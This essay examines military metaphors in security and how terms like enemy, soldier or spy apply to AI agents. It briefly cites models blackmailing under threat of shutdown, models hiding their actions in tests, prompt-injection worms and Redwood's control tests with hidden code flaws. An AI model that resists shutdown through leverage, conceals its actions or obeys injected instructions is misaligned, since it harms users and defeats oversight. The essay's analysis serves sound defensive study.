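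One of their examples is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, thought that a pilot who went through these steps faster than an opponent would keep changing the situation before the opponent could respond. Raymond and colleagues say Boyd wanted pilots to make good decisions sooner, through exhaustive training and rehearsed drills, not to decide quickly on poor information, as some people assume. They describe a company that scans for flaws once a month and takes three months to repair what it finds. A flaw that appears just after a scan can stay open for about four months, even if the company has a faster alarm.

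They also apply the army's method of studying terrain, in which officers ask what each side can see, where it can hide and which positions are worth holding. On a network, a firewall can hide a computer from outsiders as well as protect it, while a system that only blocks hostile traffic leaves the computer visible. Network defenders have an advantage that generals lack because they build the terrain themselves. For example, a company can move its valuable files and leave a convincing decoy in their place.

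These are good questions to ask about a network, but Raymond and colleagues offer no evidence that defenders who know the doctrine do better than those who don't. A company can also measure the time from flaw to repair without knowing Boyd's work.

The same summer, an analyst at the research company Forrester raised a more practical doubt in *The Militarization Of Information Security*. It opens with a parody of a strategy statement written almost entirely in military jargon. The analyst, who admitted to having written this way before, warned that companies are not the military and lack its resources, so buzzwords may lead them to spend what they have on the wrong things. The analyst also agreed with Raymond and colleagues about the misuse of terms.

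Boyd's method depends on constant practice, and an army employs people whose whole job is to train others. A wholesaler with two security staff cannot copy that training, though it can easily adopt the slogan. It might manage one drill, such as cancelling an agent's tokens and finding its copies, and that would probably help more than a collection of manuals.

### Work that does not count as fighting

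In the armed forces, how a job is described can decide careers. The most senior commands go to people who have led fighting units, and in the early 1990s computer staff counted as support. Officers who worried about attacks on networks therefore argued that their work was a kind of warfare. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University has traced how they largely won the argument by 2018, when US Cyber Command became a full combatant command. But the argument worked much better for people who attacked networks or chased intruders than for those who managed passwords, installed patches and kept the machines running, because only the first group had an enemy to point to.

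The Air Force ordered its first information warfare squadron in 1995. The squadron was supposed to attack and defend, but its commander recalled that it spent most of its time on attack. In a 1998 exercise, its attackers overwhelmed its defenders and downloaded the plan for the air missions before anyone had sent it out. Members had to serve in defence before they could move to offence. A National Research Council committee that watched the exercise thought the squadron had its priorities backwards, since defence is harder and takes more experience. It pointed out that the NSA makes its analysts break codes before they may design any.

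The joint task force that followed the Eligible Receiver exercise had a similar bias. Planners gave ten of its 19 posts to operations and four to communications, and its head of operations said in 1999, "We don't fix computers." Some officials wanted the task force to work on prevention as well, because staff in the exercise had given out passwords over the telephone and left others in the rubbish, but the armed services strongly resisted.

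But somebody had to fix them. In the same year, Air Force investigators reported on the previous year's break-ins in which intruders had gained full control of a machine. Most had happened because staff had not followed security rules or warnings, and the investigators judged only 13 per cent definitely unpreventable. In 2015 the Pentagon's leaders blamed roughly 80 per cent of incidents on poor user habits, poor management and poorly built networks. They set 11 tasks to address these problems, with deadlines in 2016. Government auditors found seven still unfinished in 2020.

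In 2010 the Air Force tried to solve the problem of status by relabelling more than 3,000 communications officers as "cyberspace" officers, although many kept doing the same jobs. One later complained in a survey that calling everything "operations" had made "support" and "maintenance" into dirty words. Robert Lee, a lieutenant who led a cyber team, objected in 2013 that installing a manufacturer's patches was maintenance and not defence, though he allowed that it might matter more than defence.

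Outside the armed forces, the word "warfare" could hinder cooperation. In the mid-1990s Captain William Gravell of the Joint Staff asked companies and trade associations to help protect the networks they shared with the military. Their lawyers and shareholders did not want to hear that they were engaged in warfare, and some of the cooperation he needed stalled. By 1995 his Information Warfare Division had become the Information Assurance Division.

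Slayton's evidence, which includes official documents and officers' recollections, is strong on who received posts and prestige. It can't show how many break-ins the neglect of maintenance caused, or that the language of war caused the neglect. The armed forces preferred fighters long before they had computers, and civilian companies with no warrior culture also put off patching.

AI has a similar imbalance, though for different reasons. Anthropic's search for flaws has produced far more reports than repairs. A company that runs agents also has dull work to do, such as removing old permissions, correcting data labels and checking that logs still arrive. If it rewards only the people who break into agents or catch them misbehaving, employees will probably put this work off.

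### The threat that is always about to arrive

Muller makes a different criticism, about how analysts think. Analysts who use the kill chain treat a trace on a computer as one step in somebody's plan and look for the next step. Every attack they find supplies more patterns to search for, which requires more monitoring, which finds more traces. In Muller's view, this keeps the threat permanently imminent and helps guarantee a market for the companies that sell the monitoring.

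The chain can also direct attention to the wrong place. An analyst who finds a newly installed program will look next for its connection to an outside server, and may miss an intruder who is moving to other machines on the same network. Muller also worries that as companies automate these searches, they build earlier judgements about who counts as an enemy into software, and people stop making those judgements afresh.

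Muller's fieldwork, which ran from 2018 to 2023 and combined observation with interviews in several countries, is good evidence of how people in the business explain their work. However, Muller examines manuals and methods more closely than particular decisions, and acknowledges that methods are simplified versions of practice. Analysts also told Muller that they build their own tools and differ in what they record, which suggests that the kill chain leaves them some freedom. Lockheed Martin's analysts correctly expected the intruders to return, but without a comparison group of analysts trained in another way, nobody can say whether the kill chain makes people see threats that are not there.

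The criticism is more convincing for AI agents, because they do many odd things for no sinister reason. In one test of label checks, an agent fetched a list of Slack channels it did not need. An analyst thinking of the chain could easily have recorded this as reconnaissance.

### Do metaphors change decisions?

Psychologists have tested whether a metaphor changes what people decide. In a 2011 experiment described in *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* (2023), people who read about crime as a wild beast were more likely to choose tougher enforcement, while those who read about it as a virus leaned towards social reform. Other researchers ran four follow-up experiments and found no such effect. The dispute has continued, and the effect may depend on the reader's politics and prior knowledge.

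Two sets of experiments come closer to computer security. In *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, Brase, Vasserman and Hsu (2017) split 274 American students into four groups of roughly equal size and gave each group a different version of a probability problem. One version was about security warnings. Out of every 100 websites, two are unsafe, and both set off a warning. Eight of the 98 safe sites also set one off. The students had to work out how likely a site is to be unsafe if a warning appears. The answer is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20 per cent. The other three versions used the same numbers in a story about disease, street assault or credit-card fraud.

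None of these more familiar settings helped. Students did best overall with the plain computer version and clearly worse with the street assault. Writing the numbers as counts, such as "2 out of 100", did help. With counts, 21.7 per cent of students solved the problem, compared with 7.4 per cent with percentages, a small to medium effect (Cohen's *h* = 0.42).

The students also rated how likely they would be to ignore the warning, from 1 (heed it) to 7 (ignore it). The average was about 2.5 for the fraud alert, 3.3 for the website and 4.6 for the coughing stranger. The choice of story accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation, which is a lot. But it may be sensible to treat a fraud alert and a cough differently.

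In a second experiment, Brase and colleagues therefore gave 234 students the website problem and suggested that some of them think of it in terms of disease, physical security or crime. The effect disappeared. All the averages fell between 3.2 and 3.8, and the metaphors accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Neither experiment included a war metaphor.

The fraud study did include it. Chinese adults read a message that called loan fraud an "enemy", a "virus" or an "issue". Among the 470 people who read a longer message full of matching language, the wording made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 482 people read two sentences in which only one word changed. Those with no experience of such fraud, either personally or through family and close friends, rated its severity 9.10 out of 11 when it was an "enemy" and 8.41 when it was an "issue", a modest difference of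 nearly 0.4 standard deviations. The wording did not change people's willingness to protect themselves or their support for government action in either experiment.

Even the one positive result is weak evidence, because it appeared in only one subgroup, for one of five measures, in one of two experiments. But people's average support for government action was already above 9 out of 11, which left little room for a metaphor to raise it.

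The experiments suggest that a single military word does little to change a decision. They are weaker evidence about someone who has used the vocabulary at work for ten years, and neither study tested security staff. Researchers could do so cheaply by showing two groups of analysts the same log of an agent deleting files, calling the agent "hostile" for one group and "faulty" for the other, and comparing what the analysts did first. They would need about 110 analysts in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as large as the one for "enemy".

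### Germs and air crashes

Metaphors may matter more when governments and companies decide who is responsible for a problem. Jisc's *Choose the right metaphor* (2020) makes this point in discussing a paper by Julia Slupska, which compares war, health and ecosystems as metaphors for cybersecurity. The choice affects whose job it is to act and what counts as success. The post also describes an earlier search for a good metaphor for the internet, which turned up only bad ones. An "information superhighway" implies that some daily deaths are acceptable, and a "Wild West" implies that everyone needs a bigger gun.

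Public health and accident investigation are the most useful alternatives to war.

| Picture | Who should act | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Armed forces, security teams | The enemy stops or loses | Mistakes and maintenance |
| Public health | Everyone, with a central authority | Fewer people fall ill | An opponent who chooses victims |
| Accident investigation | Independent investigators | The same accident does not recur | An opponent who reads the report |

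Public health suits attacks that spread, such as the Morris II email worm. Suppose an infected assistant would pass the attacker's text to R others, all of which would obey it, and that a share v of assistants are then protected. Each infected assistant now infects R × (1 − v) others, and the outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1:

v > 1 − 1/R

If R is 4, protecting just over 75 per cent of assistants is enough to stop the worm. Companies therefore have a strong reason to help each other protect their assistants, which they can easily overlook if each sees itself as defending its own position. But the calculation only holds if the worm spreads at random. A thief who wants one wholesaler's salary file can check whether that wholesaler's assistant is protected. People who talk of "hygiene" also tend to blame the employee who opened the wrong email, when a better-designed system might have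 made the email harmless.

Accident investigators start by assuming that several things went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board looks for the causes of a crash and leaves legal blame to others, and pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a separate NASA scheme. This approach suits the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's mistakes in setting up the test and the models' behaviour both contributed.

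In 2022 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board on the same pattern. In 2024 the board concluded that a Chinese group's break-in to Microsoft's email service had been preventable, and described a series of errors by Microsoft. Investigators who concentrated on the enemy might have missed those errors. However, the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

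The comparison with air-crash investigation has other limits. Attackers, unlike metal fatigue, adapt to the findings of an inquiry. A crash investigation often takes a year or more, by which time a company may have replaced the AI model involved. A no-blame policy can also be too lenient on a company that saved money by leaving out safeguards.

### Enemies, soldiers and spies

The label people give an event can have consequences. Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer observe in *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* that every cyberattack starts a public argument over whether it was terrorism, and that the answer matters a good deal. People have begun to have similar arguments about AI agents, calling them rogues, enemies, obedient soldiers or, in the insider comparison, spies.

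These descriptions usually assume hostile intent. Suppose the wholesaler's manager tells an agent to "clear the old supplier accounts", meaning pay what the company still owes, and the agent deletes the accounts instead. Its token is valid, nobody has deceived it, and its reading of the request is reasonable. An investigator looking for an enemy will search the mail for injected instructions and find none. The useful fixes are a tool that cannot delete accounts with unpaid balances and a rule that the agent asks when a request could mean two things.

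Nobody has reliable figures for how often each cause occurs. If the wholesaler recorded 40 unwanted actions in three months and found that 22 were plain errors, 12 came from unclear requests and six from manipulation, even a perfect defence against attackers would prevent only six. Those six might still cause most of the losses, since an attacker aims for the salary file and errors usually don't involve it. A company therefore needs to record the damage from each action as well as its cause.

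The language of war also suggests a border with the enemy on the far side. This suits agents poorly, because an agent has to read what strangers send, and even a trusted colleague's message can do harm if it is out of date or badly worded. Checks should apply to each action the agent takes, wherever the request came from.

Deterrence works on people who expect a penalty and care about it. A penalty can't discourage a mistake that an agent didn't choose to make, and a hijacked agent may treat the attacker's text as its orders. In Anthropic's experiment, the threat of shutdown helped lead models to blackmail. Fines and contracts can still deter the companies that build and run agents, so it makes sense to direct the threats at those companies.

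Comparing an AI agent to a soldier is more flattering than comparing it to an enemy, but it implies a chain of command. Microsoft's draft code has something like one, since it ranks its own rules above the company using a model and that company above the user. This helps when orders conflict openly. It helps less when an order is forged, because a model receives a stranger's order as text like any other and can't check it against a commanding officer's face and voice, as a soldier could. The comparison also makes disobedience look like the main danger, although prompt injection works by getting the model to obey. Armies have learned not to rely on obedience alone. They explain the purpose of an order so that a junior officer can tell when following it literally would defeat that purpose. A manager can do the same for an agent by adding "so that we owe nobody money" to an instruction.

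A spy has a loyalty to conceal and deceives an employer over a long period. In some tests, models have hidden what they were doing, so investigators should not rule out this kind of deception. But an agent hijacked by instructions in an email may behave perfectly again as soon as that text is gone. If the company treats the agent as a spy and replaces its model, the new model may follow the same instructions.

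### Assuming the worst

A good reply to all this is that engineers do not need an accurate description of an agent to build safeguards around it, and that it is safer for them to assume the agent is hostile. Bernard Peters gave the same advice about programs in 1967, and Satya Nadella gave it about AI models in 2026. In 2023 researchers at Redwood Research made it the basis of a method they called AI control, in which they tested safeguards by having a model try to insert hidden flaws into programs. Researchers can run such a test without believing that the model is actually hostile.

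The reasoning is sound for limits on access, which block a harmful action whatever its cause. An agent that can only draft ledger entries cannot delete supplier accounts, whether through malice, a forged order or a misreading.

It is less helpful for mistakes an agent makes within its limits. An agent may enter £1,900 as £9,100 in a draft it is allowed to make, or forget an invoice. Access rules don't prevent either mistake, so the company needs ordinary quality checks, such as comparing the totals with the supplier's statement at the end of the month.

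Safeguards designed for the worst case also stop honest work, as the tests of label checks showed. An engineer who imagines an opponent of unlimited skill can justify almost any restriction, so somebody has to weigh the value of each safeguard against the work it prevents. The worst case should probably determine the safeguards for payments, but it should not for a summary of public news.

Once the agent has stopped, the investigator no longer needs to assume an attack and should consider error and confusion just as seriously. If the company treats every incident as an attack and every careless instruction as help for the enemy, the manager who wrote "clear the old supplier accounts" has a good reason to keep quiet about it, and the investigators may then spend a week looking for an intruder.
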